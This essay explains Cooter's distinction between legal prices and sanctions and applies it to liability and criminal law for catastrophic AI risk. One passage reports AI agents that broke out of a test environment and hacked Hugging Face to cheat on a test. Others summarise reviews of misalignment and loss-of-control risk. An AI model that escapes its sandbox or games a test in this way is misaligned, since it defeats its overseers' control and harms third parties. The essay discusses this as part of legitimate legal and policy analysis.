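# Prices versus sanctions for harms that cannot be compensated, and the case of catastrophic AI risk

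## How the law discourages harm, and the argument about AI

In law and economics, the field that applies economic theory to legal rules, a price is a payment the law requires for conduct it permits, and a sanction is a detriment it imposes for conduct it forbids. For example, a toll for driving into a city centre is a price, while a prison term for driving there drunk is a sanction. Robert Cooter (1945–2025), an economist who spent more than forty years on the law faculty at the University of California, Berkeley, made this distinction in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in its profile *Robert D. Cooter*, credits him with fundamental contributions to the law of torts, contracts and property.

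A company that builds a very capable AI system may expose strangers to a small chance of a harm so large that the company could not pay for it. Charging the company for the harm would then do little to make it careful. The distinction between prices and sanctions therefore supports an argument that the law should forbid the dangerous conduct and punish it with something other than a bill for the harm. A factory beside a river can illustrate most of the basic ideas from law and economics needed to follow this argument.

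### External costs and damages

Suppose the factory stores chemicals upstream of a fish farm. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that a tank leaks and kills $1 million worth of fish. A safety valve that costs $30,000 a year would cut the chance to 1 percent. The expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) would fall from $50,000 a year to $10,000, so the valve is worth having because it saves $10,000 more than it costs. But the fish belong to somebody else, so an owner who looks only at the factory's accounts sees a $30,000 expense with no return.

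The dead fish are an external cost, meaning a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose activity causes it. The remedy, which economists call internalisation, is to make that person bear the cost, and a tax can do this. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil says a tax suits carbon emissions because officials can estimate how much an extra ton of carbon dioxide adds to climate change, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular chimney. For AI, he prefers to internalise the cost through lawsuits, because he thinks outsiders can hardly measure how much risk a given decision inside an AI laboratory adds, but victims of harm caused by an AI system can probably trace it to that system and the people who built it.

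The lawsuits Weil has in mind fall under tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them or damage their property. His examples in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, include car accidents, punches, scratched car doors and medical malpractice. Damages are the money a court orders the injurer to pay. For example, a driver who dents a parked car owes its owner the cost of the repair.

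Tort law has two main rules for accidents, which Shavell (2008) defines in *Liability for Accidents*. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any accident he causes. A demolition firm, for example, pays for a neighbour's cracked wall however carefully it laid the charge. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if he took less care than the courts require, so a motorist who skids on ice that no careful driver could have seen pays nothing. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

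How much care is enough? Economists usually answer with the Hand rule, named after the American judge Learned Hand. An actor owes a precaution when its cost is less than the expected harm it prevents:

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the loss without and with the precaution. The valve costs $30,000, which is less than the $40,000 reduction in expected loss, (0.05 − 0.01) × $1 million, so a factory that leaves it out is negligent.

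Either rule gives the owner a reason to buy the valve. It cuts the factory's expected damages from $50,000 a year to $10,000 under strict liability, and to nothing under negligence, since a factory with the valve has taken due care. Under negligence, the fish farm bears the remaining $10,000 a year of harm from leaks, while under strict liability the factory does. Strict liability therefore also gives the owner a reason to look for a better valve than any on the market, or to shut down if the business earns less than the harm it still does.

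An article on the legal site Lawfare notes that AI developers already owe reasonable care to everyone their work foreseeably puts at risk, so negligent developers may owe damages for physical injury or property damage under existing law. Weil still wants strict liability for the most advanced systems. He argues that a negligence rule would require developers only to adopt well-established safety practices, and that no established practice can yet make a highly capable AI system reliably safe.

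### Fines, crimes and the expected penalty

Damages are paid to the victim only after someone has suffered harm, whereas a fine is paid to the state and can be imposed before any harm occurs. For example, an inspector who finds that the factory lacks a required valve can fine it $20,000 even if no tank has ever leaked.

Because not every offender is caught, a calculating one weighs the gain from an offense against the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of bearing it. Say the factory saves $15,000 by tipping a load of waste into the river at night. The fine is $100,000 and inspectors catch one load in ten. The expected penalty is $10,000, so an owner who cares only about money will tip the waste. The state can deter the owner by raising the fine above $150,000 or by catching more than 15% of loads. Gary Becker built the economic study of crime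 on this kind of calculation in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). The calculation leaves out shame, habit and respect for the law, which keep many people honest even when breaking the law would be profitable.

Criminal offences add public condemnation and, for individuals, the possibility of prison, but the prosecution must usually prove a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). Depending on the offence, this may be intention, knowledge, recklessness (taking a risk one knows to be unjustified) or, less often, negligence. A manager who orders staff to empty a drum of solvent into the river after dark has a guilty state of mind, but a worker who trips and knocks the drum in does not.

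Some offences do not require this element. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that in British law a defendant can be guilty of a strict liability offence without intending harm or being careless, and that chemical manufacturers face such liability when their products get into waterways or the air. The paper considers treating developers the same way when they lose control of AI agents, which are systems that act on their own over many steps. It adds that a developer might reply that researchers have tried for years to meet the required standard of safety without success.

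Strict liability becomes harder to defend as the punishment grows. Darryl Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict liability to regulatory and public welfare offences with modest penalties. Where the penalty and the stigma are severe, the Court presumes that the prosecution must prove fault. So a legislature that wants to imprison people over AI risk will normally have to decide what a defendant must have known or intended, as well as which acts to prohibit.

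Companies raise a further difficulty because a company has no mind of its own. American law attributes to a company what its employees do within their jobs and for its benefit, while English law focuses on its senior managers. Both rules assume that some person had a guilty mind, but Slabe describes a recent case in which perhaps nobody did. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in an effort to cheat on the test. A person who did the same would have committed several crimes, but Slabe finds no offence that squarely fits what happened. Instead of suing, Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe wants Congress to create a new corporate offence because damages only move money from one party to another, while a conviction declares the conduct wrong and can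 support an order to withdraw a model.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most harm from AI is of a size that courts routinely handle. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, an ordinary lawsuit can in principle make the company pay. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death, or damage too large for any company or insurer to cover. According to Lawfare, an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure could do more damage than Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion.

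"Causes or enables" covers two kinds of event. A terrorist group might kill people with a biological weapon that an AI system helped it make, or the system itself might do the damage, against the wishes of everyone who built or used it. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) lists cyberattacks, misuse for bioweapons and loss of human control as the main concerns. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It also records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

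*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little consensus among experts on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Many believe that the most advanced systems could soon cause major catastrophes, and some think human extinction is possible.

The companies themselves now treat the question as one they have to answer. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a risk report in which it judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. (A misaligned system pursues aims that its makers did not intend.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, checked the reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and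 less to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review and did not remove anything from it. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November and covered the danger that AI systems speed up AI research itself. METR again accepted that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

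### The argument in six steps

The case for forbidding such risks, and for punishing them with something other than money, runs as follows.

1. **A price guides conduct well only if it matches the harm.** If the factory owes $1 million for a leak that does $1 million of damage, the valve saves it $40,000 a year and the owner buys one. If it owes only $100,000, the valve saves it $4,000 and the owner does without.
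2. **No payment makes good an AI catastrophe.** The dead cannot receive compensation, and survivors may not regard any sum as equal to what they lost.
3. **The damages would exceed what any developer could pay.** Even if a court put a figure on the harm, the award would bankrupt the company and leave most of it unpaid.
4. **So the price gives too weak a signal.** A developer can lose no more than everything it has. From its own point of view a disaster that costs ten times its worth is no worse than one that costs exactly its worth.
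5. **A sanction need only outweigh the actor's gain.** Lawmakers who want to stop an act altogether do not have to measure the harm. It is enough that the expected penalty is larger than whatever the actor stands to gain by breaking the rule.
6. **Fines cannot do this reliably, so the punishment must be something other than money.** When the gain is large and the chance of detection small, the necessary fine may itself be more than the company can pay. Prison, disqualification from running a company and loss of a licence do not depend on its bank balance in the same way.

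Others have already published parts of this argument, sometimes to support different conclusions. Weil argues that nobody could enforce an award of damages after a true catastrophe, because the liable company would be bankrupt or, worse, the legal system would have stopped working. An essay in the magazine Noema, *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, adds that beyond a certain point a company has no financial reason to care how much more harm it might do. Weil still proposes a financial remedy, in which courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a system does a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. Slabe wants a criminal offence, but his reasons have more to do with condemnation and reform than with how much a company would pay, and he would acquit a company that proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Neither Weil nor Slabe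 cites Cooter.

The six steps also rely on the unstated premise that lawmakers can specify which conduct to forbid and that forbidding it is worth the benefits lost. Both conditions are easily met for drunk driving, because police can measure blood alcohol and society loses very little when drunk people stay off the road. Both are harder to meet for AI development. Weil doubts that a regulator could write rules that would ensure safety, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. Slabe worries more about the lost benefits. Transporting nuclear waste serves a single purpose, so society loses little if some of it is deterred. The useful applications of AI are not limited in this way, and convicting careful developers along with careless ones would deter work that people want done.

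## Prices and sanctions in Cooter's theory

Legal philosophers have traditionally described law as a set of commands backed by threats, while economists tend to describe it as a list of official prices for behaviour that harms other people. Cooter wrote *Prices and Sanctions* to join the two views. According to *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of the article in the journal *Regulation*, he thought lawyers failed to see that officials cannot run an economy efficiently by giving orders, and economists failed to see that some misbehaviour should not be for sale.

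### The jump in cost

A sanction divides possible acts into a permitted zone and a forbidden zone, and the actor's costs usually jump at the border. On a street with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour and a $200 fine for exceeding it, a driver who speeds up from 50 to 51 goes from risking no fine to risking the full $200. A price has no such border. If the city charges 10 cents for every kilometre driven, the fiftieth kilometre of the day costs the same as the first.

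Cooter concluded that people respond differently to sanctions and prices. Suppose the fine for speeding is $200 and the police catch one speeder in ten, so the expected fine is $20, and speeding saves most drivers time worth about $10. If the city cuts the fine to $180, the expected fine is still $18 and most drivers still obey. If it lowers the limit to 40, nearly all of those drivers slow down. Drivers therefore respond much more to a change in the limit than to a moderate change in the fine or the chance of detection. With a price, the amount matters a great deal. When a city raises a toll from $3 to $4, every driver who values the trip at $3.50 stays away.

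Cooter applied the distinction to the two main rules of tort law. Strict liability is a price. A demolition firm that pays for every wall it cracks can choose how carefully to work, and each extra precaution slightly reduces its expected bill. Negligence is a sanction because liability drops to zero once the injurer takes due care.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can spend $0, $4,000, $8,000 or $12,000 a year on care, and the expected annual harm to other people is then $22,000, $12,000, $5,000 or $2,000, respectively. The best level of care for society is the one with the lowest total of spending and expected harm. The totals are $22,000, $16,000, $13,000 and $14,000, so the company should spend $8,000.

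Each of the last four columns below gives the company's expected total cost of care and damages under a different rule. The lowest figure in each column, in bold, marks the level of care that a company concerned only with money will choose.

| Care | Expected harm | Price, full damages | Price, half damages | Sanction, standard at 8, half damages | Sanction, standard at 12, full damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
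| 0 | 22 | 22 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | **10** | 10 | 16 |
| 8 | 5 | **13** | 10.5 | **8** | 13 |
| 12 | 2 | 14 | 13 | 12 | **12** |

With full damages, a price leads the company to choose the best level, because its costs then equal society's. If courts award only half the harm, the company stops at 4, because going to 8 would cost it another 4 and save it only 3.5 in expected damages, even though it would prevent 7 in expected harm.

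The sanction still works despite this error. With the standard at 8, the company owes nothing once it spends 8, while each lower level of care would cost it at least 10 even at half damages, so it complies. It keeps spending 8 as long as courts award more than about 36 percent of the harm, however far they overshoot. A price leads the company to spend 8 only if damages are between about 57 and 133 percent of the harm. Below that range it takes too little care, and above it too much.

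An error in the standard has the opposite effect. If a court wrongly demands 12, the company spends 12, because falling short would cost it at least 13. The last 4 it spends prevents only 3 of harm. Under a price with full damages, nobody has to name the right level of care, and the company chooses to spend 8 on its own.

Low damages are tolerable only if liability jumps when a company falls below the standard of care, and negligence law does not always produce a full jump. Courts usually ask whether the missing care would have prevented the accident. Suppose a company that spends 4 on care causes expected harm of 12, of which 5 would have happened even if it had spent the required 8. If courts leave out that 5 and award only half of the remaining 7, the company expects to pay 3.5 in damages, for a total of 7.5. Complying would cost 8, so the company again stops at 4. A fixed fine of 10 for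 falling short of the standard would restore the jump.

### When to price and when to forbid

Cooter used these effects to derive a rule for choosing between prices and sanctions. To set a good price, officials must measure the external harm correctly. To set a good sanction, they must correctly draw the line between permitted and forbidden conduct. They should therefore use a price when the size of the harm is easier to learn than the right conduct, and a sanction when the reverse is true.

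A price suits road congestion because a city can estimate how much delay one more car adds at rush hour, but it cannot know which trips are worth making. For sponges left inside surgical patients, a sanction is more suitable. Every hospital knows that staff should count the sponges before closing a wound, but the harm from a forgotten sponge varies greatly between patients.

The teaching site Living Economics restates the rule in terms of who knows an activity's costs and benefits. Officials may be the best judges of its social costs, while private people are the best judges of its benefits. A price then lets each person weigh the benefit against a charge that officials have worked out. In other activities, people can easily become either injurers or victims in an accident, so they know both the costs and the benefits. These activities usually have a community standard of proper behaviour,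 which the law can enforce with a sanction. The standard also saves people from weighing costs and benefits each time they act.

Cooter's rule compares the costs of two kinds of information, but the two kinds overlap. In the example, 8 is the right standard only because the expected harms are 22, 12, 5 and 2. A court that underestimated each harm by half and set the standard with the Hand rule would demand 4. It would make the same mistake as an official who set a price at half the harm. So a sanction avoids the need to measure harm only when the standard comes from another source, such as professional custom, long experience with accidents, or a moral rule people already accept.

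The rule also assumes that officials can learn at least one of the harm and the right precautions well enough. With a new and fast-changing technology such as AI, both may be very uncertain. The choice between prices and sanctions then depends on which mistake costs society more. In the example, setting damages at half the harm raises the total cost to society by 3, from 13 to 16. Setting the standard at 12 raises it by only 1, but setting it at 4 raises it by 3, because a company that spends 4 owes nothing and has no reason to spend more.

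### How to recognise a sanction

Legislatures do not always make clear whether they have chosen a price or a sanction. The summary in *Regulation* gives two signs. A price usually varies with the harm and ignores the actor's state of mind, since its purpose is to make the actor bear the cost of the activity. A sanction usually varies with the actor's state of mind, with heavier penalties for deliberate or malicious conduct, and it may stay the same whatever the harm. For example, a congestion charge is the same for a driver who enters the city by mistake and one who enters on purpose. The law punishes a planned killing far more severely than a careless one, although the victim dies in both cases.

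Cooter and Siegel (2012), in *Not the Power to Destroy*, added repetition to these signs and used them to distinguish taxes from penalties in American constitutional law. They ask three questions about any payment that the law demands:

- Is it larger than almost everyone's expected benefit from the conduct?
- Does the amount depend on the actor's state of mind, especially on intention?
- Does the amount rise when the actor repeats the conduct?

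If all three answers are yes, the payment is almost certainly a penalty, which prevents the conduct and so raises little money. If all three are no, it is almost certainly a tax, which reduces the conduct without ending it and so raises revenue. If the answers are mixed, Cooter and Siegel want direct evidence of what people do. In Cooter's earlier terms, the ideal pollution tax is a price and a penalty is a sanction.

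Penalties should rise with intent and repetition because the basic penalty is large enough to deter most people, but someone who breaks the rule deliberately or repeatedly has shown that it was too small to deter him. The law therefore raises the penalty until breaking the rule no longer benefits him. A tax collector has no reason to do this, and income tax rates don't rise because someone earned the money deliberately or also earned money the year before.

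Traffic law contains both types. The charge for overstaying at a parking meter is called a fine, but it does not rise for drivers who overstay intentionally or often, and many people weigh it against the value of their time and choose to overstay. Cooter and Siegel class this charge as a tax. They class highway speeding fines, which rise with each offence until the driver loses his licence, as penalties.

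The distinction between a tax and a penalty decided an important case in 2012. The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to buy health insurance or make a payment to the tax authority, which Congress called a "penalty". Congress may tax non-commercial conduct, but its power over commerce does not let it penalise such conduct. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius*, held that the payment was a tax. Although Roberts cited no law review articles, Cooter and Siegel had posted a draft with very similar reasoning five months earlier. They pointed out that the payment was low enough for many people to prefer it to insurance, and that it did not rise with intent or repetition. The Congressional Budget Office expected the payment to raise several billion dollars a year.

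### People who obey the law because it is the law

All three of Cooter and Siegel's questions concern what the actor has to pay. Dale Nance, a law professor, objected in *Guidance Rules and Enforcement Rules* (1997) that the jump in cost does not capture what a prohibition adds for people who obey the law because it is the law. He separates guidance rules, which set out what people may and may not do, from enforcement rules, which govern how officials respond when someone breaks a guidance rule. A graph of the actor's costs describes only the enforcement.

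Four possible laws about a factory's waste illustrate the difference:

- The factory may discharge more than 50 barrels a month, and owes $100 for each barrel above 50.
- The factory may discharge more than 50 barrels a month, and owes $100,000 for any month in which it does.
- The factory must not discharge more than 50 barrels a month. If it does, it owes $100 for each barrel above 50.
- The factory must not discharge more than 50 barrels a month. If it does, it owes $100,000 for that month.

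An owner who considers only the factory's finances cares whether the charge is $100 a barrel or a flat $100,000, but not whether the law uses "may" or "must not". An owner who believes in obeying the law stops at 50 barrels if the wording is "must not", however small the charge, and considers the finances only if it is "may".

Suppose that 100 factories each gain $150 from every barrel above 50, and that 60 of the owners obey prohibitions as a matter of principle. With the same charge of $100 a barrel, all 100 factories exceed the limit if the law permits it, but only 40 do if the law forbids it. This is awkward for Cooter because he defines prices and sanctions by what the law permits and forbids, but bases his predictions on the jump in cost. A legislature can impose either a prohibition or a jump in cost without the other.

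In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that anyone who wants to know what the law is should look at it as a bad man does, who cares only about what will happen to him. Such a man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. Holmes offered this view as a way for lawyers to separate legal questions from moral ones, not as a recommendation of the bad man's conduct.

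In *Antitrust Suits by Targets of Tender Offers* (1982), Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that managers not only may but should break regulatory laws when doing so is profitable. In their view, the penalty measures how much the legislature wants firms to give up to comply, so a firm that gains more than the penalty by breaking the rule has in effect done what the legislature asked. They excluded violence and other acts that people regard as wrong in themselves, but for the rest of regulatory law they treated every fine as a price.

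The argument relies heavily on the penalties being set correctly. The owner in the previous section who tipped waste into the river at night risked a $100,000 fine but expected to lose only $10,000. Perhaps the legislature chose $100,000 because it wanted nobody to tip waste at all, and either overestimated how many offenders inspectors would catch or gave the inspectors too little money. We cannot tell which from the amount of the fine. Corporate law also rejects the argument. Courts in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, treat a director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit as disloyal to the company.

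How many people behave like Holmes's bad man is a question of fact. Cooter and Siegel, who quote Holmes with approval, think that most people respond more to the amount than to the wording for ordinary taxes, traffic violations and many other payments. They acknowledge a contrary view from Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, who wrote that the word "penalty" affects behaviour more than the word "tax" because it suggests a broken rule. Coffee (1992), in *Paradigms Lost*, cites surveys by Tom Tyler, who found that people comply with the law largely because they regard it as morally legitimate, and much less because of its threats. Surveys may exaggerate this, since respondents like to think well of themselves. Experiments on fines give more direct evidence.

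Both views can be right about different people. Law-abiding people obey a prohibition even when the penalty is small. But a law about very dangerous conduct also has to restrain the people least inclined to obey, and for them the size of the penalty matters.

### Why the law does not simply charge for crimes

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, note that students new to economics sometimes ask why a thief who values a stolen object more than its owner does should not be allowed to keep it and pay for it. The simplest answer is that the police do not catch every thief, so those they catch must pay more than the value of what they took. Calabresi and Melamed think this answer is incomplete, because thieves should pay more than that value even if the police caught all of them.

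Their fuller answer depends on the three ways the law can protect a right, which they call an entitlement. A property rule lets others take the entitlement only by agreeing a price with its holder. A liability rule lets others take or destroy it without asking if they pay a value set by a court or another public body. A rule of inalienability forbids the holder to sell it in some or all circumstances. The same house can come under all three rules. A neighbour must buy it from the owner, the government can take it for a road and pay the assessed value, and a sale by an owner who is drunk or incompetent does not count.

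Charging the thief the value of the object would turn the owner's property rule into a liability rule. Suppose a painting would fetch $10,000 at auction, but its owner would not sell it for less than $15,000. A thief who values it at $12,000 would take it and pay the owner the auction price. The painting would move to someone who values it less, leaving the thief $2,000 better off and the owner $5,000 worse off. If the thief had to negotiate with the owner instead, there would be no sale.

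Because officials seldom know what an object is worth to its owner, Calabresi and Melamed want the penalty for theft to include an "undefinable kicker" on top of the object's value. The kicker is meant to keep people from converting property rules into liability rules at will. In Cooter's terms, it creates a jump in cost between buying the object and taking it. Anyone who values the object more than its owner does can still make an offer.

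A driver could not have negotiated beforehand with everyone he might hit, so causing an accident does not bypass a bargain in this way, and the law requires only damages. Pollution is an intermediate case. A factory's owner often knows whom it will harm, but when there are many neighbours, some will hold out for more money and others will leave the bargaining to everyone else. Calabresi and Melamed accept a liability rule in many of these cases too. They prefer injunctions or criminal sanctions where the parties could have bargained, or where it is sufficiently clear who can avoid the harm most cheaply.

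An AI developer that exposes millions of strangers to a small risk resembles the driver more than the thief, because it could not negotiate with all of them. Protecting bargaining is therefore a weak reason to forbid what it does. A stronger reason is that the developer can avoid the harm more easily, since it can usually do more about the risk than the strangers can. But Calabresi and Melamed were discussing people who deliberately take something from others, whereas a company that runs a risk may hope that nothing happens.

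They also give reasons for forbidding some transactions even between willing parties. People alive today might accept a level of pollution that does them no serious harm but leaves later generations, who have no part in the bargain, with a hazardous environment they cannot repair. Cooter later developed a different reason for not relying on prices, based on losses that no payment can compensate.

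Calabresi and Melamed concentrate on incentives, but unlike Holmes they think motive matters. In a footnote they describe the state's use of moral rules and feelings of obligation as crucial and "terribly efficient". Their article explains why a society might adopt a prohibition, but not how people's sense of obligation then makes it effective.

### Tort law, criminal law and the line between them

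John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, used Cooter's terms to distinguish civil law from criminal law. He argued that civil law, including torts, typically sets prices, while criminal law prohibits. In his view, civil penalties are for useful activities that impose costs on others, and the state should reserve criminal penalties for conduct with no social value. Coffee quotes Easterbrook, by then a federal judge, as saying that the optimal amount of fraud is zero. The optimal amount of pollution is above zero, because eliminating it would mean closing most of industry.

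Coffee holds that a payment can exceed the losses of the victims who sue and still be a price. Suppose a chemical spill costs each of 100 households $1,000, and only 20 of them sue. If each wins $1,000, the company pays $20,000 for $100,000 of harm. Adding a civil penalty of $80,000, or awarding $5,000 to each household that sued, would raise the total to $100,000, which is the right price. In his view, the payment becomes a prohibition only when the total exceeds all the costs that the company's activity imposes on society.

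Coffee wanted a clear border between civil and criminal law because he thought American law had begun to attach criminal penalties to standards too vague for criminal punishment. A judge may say that a trustee must show the most delicate sense of honour, and the vagueness of that standard does little harm in a civil case. But if breaking it can mean prison, people cannot tell when they are safe. Coffee asks readers to imagine a society that punishes speeding with death. The penalty might save many lives on the road and lead to only a few executions, but drivers would live in constant fear of speeding by mistake, and many would drive very slowly or stop driving. He concludes that the legislature should decide what to prohibit, define the conduct in advance and give fair warning.

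Coffee also doubts that the choice between prices and sanctions depends mainly on the cost of information. He thinks moral certainty may matter more: people use sanctions when they are sure which standard they want and will tolerate few departures from it. This explains the law of theft quite well, since people judge stealing to be wrong without studying its costs. It explains speed limits less well, because no moral principle makes 50 kilometres an hour better than 55. Cooter's account fits speed limits better, because a traffic engineer can choose a reasonable limit more easily than a court can price the danger of each car on each street.

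As a description of existing law, Coffee's mapping conflicts with Cooter's own article. Coffee gives negligence as an example of conduct that civil law prices, whereas Cooter classes it as a sanction. They disagree because Coffee looks at the size of the payment, which for negligence does not normally exceed the harm, while Cooter looks at the jump in the actor's costs when the actor falls short of due care.

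Nance's distinction supports Cooter's classification in another way. Negligence law has a guidance rule that requires motorists to drive with reasonable care, and courts respond to a breach by awarding damages. Being able to pay those damages does not give a motorist permission to drive carelessly. So tort law contains prohibitions as well as prices, and a legislature can forbid an act without making it a crime, for example through a civil penalty that rises each time a company repeats the act.

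## Losses that money cannot make good

If a delivery van crushes a parked bicycle and the driver pays for an identical one, the owner has lost little more than an afternoon. Economists call compensation perfect when it leaves the victim as well off as if the harm had never happened. In *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, Cooter (1999) argues that the law should not permit everything and charge for the damage, partly because perfect compensation is impossible for some losses. If it were always possible and always paid, victims would not care what injurers did, and the law could rely on charging alone.

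Compensation works best for things with a close substitute. *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses* (Cooter 2003) compares a barrel of oil with an impressionist painting. An owner who loses the oil can buy another barrel at the market price, but one whose painting burns cannot replace it, and its market price may be less than it was worth to her. She would probably have sold it at some higher price, though, and a payment of that size would leave her no worse off.

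Most parents could not name a sum that would leave them indifferent between a living child and a dead child plus the money, and Cooter finds it repugnant even to look for one.

When someone is killed, the person who lost the most also cannot be compensated. Under the old common law, the right to sue died with the victim, so an injurer often owed less for killing someone than for maiming him. American states changed this with statutes that let relatives sue for their own losses, but judges give jurors little help with the amount. In Massachusetts, they tell jurors to use common sense to convert the death into dollars. Cooter compares this to a homeless person who invites a guest to his house and tells the guest to find it by common sense. The statutes would also fail if an AI catastrophe killed everyone, because no relatives would be left to sue and no court would be left to hear them.

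### Hard to value, beyond price, or too large to pay

A payment can fail to make good a loss for three reasons, which people often confuse.

- **The loss is hard to value.** Some sum would compensate the victim, but the court cannot find out what it is. Cooter and Ulen, in *Law & Economics*, a textbook, imagine a man who would accept a certain amount for the loss of an arm. Arms have no market price, and if the court asks him for the figure, he may not know it or may exaggerate.
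- **The loss is incommensurable with money.** No sum would compensate the victim, however long he thought about it.
- **The damages are unpayable.** The court may know exactly what the loss is worth, but the injurer does not have the money.

A loss that money cannot make good is different from a loss that the person responsible cannot pay for. If a tenant with $5,000 in the bank burns down a $10 million warehouse, the loss is easy to value and money could fully compensate the owner, but the tenant cannot pay. Similarly, a cyberattack that did $500 billion of damage to factories and killed nobody would bankrupt most companies held liable for it, although every machine it destroyed had a price. By contrast, a well-insured haulage firm whose lorry kills a child can pay whatever the court awards, but the award does not compensate the parents. The second step in the argument about AI concerns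 losses without a money equivalent, and the third concerns damages that nobody can pay, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Cooter gives several reasons why a loss may be incommensurable with money. Some people cannot connect death and money in their minds. Some things, such as being loved for one's own sake, lose their meaning when someone pays for them. The reason can also be a matter of principle, as when a person who believes it is wrong to sell parts of the body refuses to sell an eye at any price. Here Cooter draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who describes a norm as an "exclusionary reason", meaning a reason to disregard certain other considerations.

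Under his legal test, a loss is incompensable if a reasonable person could not find a money equivalent for it. He does not ask whether people are right to think this way.

### Why an incompensable loss is a reason to forbid

In his 1999 article, Cooter returns to the choice between pricing an act and forbidding it. A price protects victims fully only if the payment compensates them. When no payment can, Cooter thinks the law should instead aim to deter the wrong by making the injurer pay more than he gained.

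Cooter and Ulen apply the same reasoning to violent crime. They say it makes little sense to ask how much money a person would want for letting someone attack him with a hammer. The state therefore forbids assault and punishes it.

Assault is an easy case because it is intentional and has almost no social value. Accidents are harder because cars kill children every year, and money cannot compensate for those deaths any more than for a murder, but no country forbids driving. Instead, the law forbids driving too fast or leaving a child without a seat belt. Cooter (1999) gives the example of a California norm that drivers make sure children wear seat belts. He thinks juries are much surer about which precautions a driver owes a child than about what sum would compensate the parents.

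For accidents, then, the fact that money cannot compensate for a loss is a reason to require reasonable care, but not by itself a reason to forbid the activity. Applied to AI, Cooter's argument would justify forbidding developers from running unreasonable risks, but someone would still have to decide which risks are unreasonable. The argument does not lead directly to imprisonment or other nonmonetary punishments, because Cooter proposes to enforce the standard of care with damages.

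### Hand rule damages

Cooter proposes that courts set damages for a loss that has no money equivalent by looking at how reasonable people deal with the risk of that loss. Parents who would never sell a child's life still decide how much to spend on car seats, smoke alarms and bicycle helmets.

Courts normally use the Hand rule to work out from the size of a loss how much care an injurer owed. Cooter turns the rule around. The court starts with a precaution that most people agree is reasonable, and works out the damages:

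L = B / p

Here B is the most that a reasonable person would spend on the precaution, p is how much the precaution reduces the probability of the loss, and L is the amount of damages. Suppose a reasonable person would spend $100 to cut the risk of an accidental death by 1 in 10,000. Then L is $100 ÷ 0.0001, or $1 million. If 10,000 people each took this precaution, they would together spend $1 million and expect to save one life.

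A company that expects to pay $1 million for each death will spend up to $100 to reduce the chance of a death by 1 in 10,000. It will therefore take as much care with strangers' lives as a reasonable person takes in daily life. In 1999 Cooter called this the "risk equivalent" method because it equates money with risk rather than with life.

His main example in 2003 is a worker whose employer accidentally exposes him to a chemical. The exposure raises his chance of dying from lung cancer in 20 years from 1 percent to 2 percent. He would have paid $15,000 to avoid this extra risk, and would have accepted $15,000 to run it, but he cannot imagine any sum for which he would accept certain death from cancer. The $15,000 is made up as follows:

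| Cost to the worker | Amount |
|---|---|
| Moving to a neighbourhood with cleaner air | $1,000 |
| Higher health and life insurance premiums | $2,000 |
| Fear and anxiety over 20 years | $5,000 |
| Pure risk | $7,000 |

Pure risk is the amount a person would pay to avoid a danger, leaving aside its other effects on him. He would pay this amount even if the danger didn't worry him.

The employer could pay the worker $15,000 for exposing him to a 1% risk of death, or it could wait and pay his heirs $15,000 ÷ 0.01, or $1.5 million, if the exposure kills him. The employer's incentive is the same either way, because if it exposes 100 workers, it will pay $1.5 million for the exposures or expect to pay $1.5 million for one death. Courts almost always wait for the harm, since few exposures end in injury and waiting means far fewer trials.

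The two systems differ more for victims. The economist Kip Viscusi, whom Cooter cites, opposes using figures of this kind to set damages because such damages give victims too much insurance. A child's death does not increase the parents' need for money, so few parents insure a child's life. Cooter replies that parents should be able to sell their right to sue in advance and spend the proceeds on their living children, though he admits that the law mostly prevents such sales.

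If courts adopted the method, damages would probably rise. An expert panel of the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended a value of $5.9 million, in 1997 dollars, for each life a regulation was expected to save. In a 1996 survey of state courts, the median award in 28 successful motor vehicle cases with a wrongful death claim was $927,125. Cooter warns that the sample is small and that some accidents may have killed more than one person, but he thinks the gap is too wide for better data to close.

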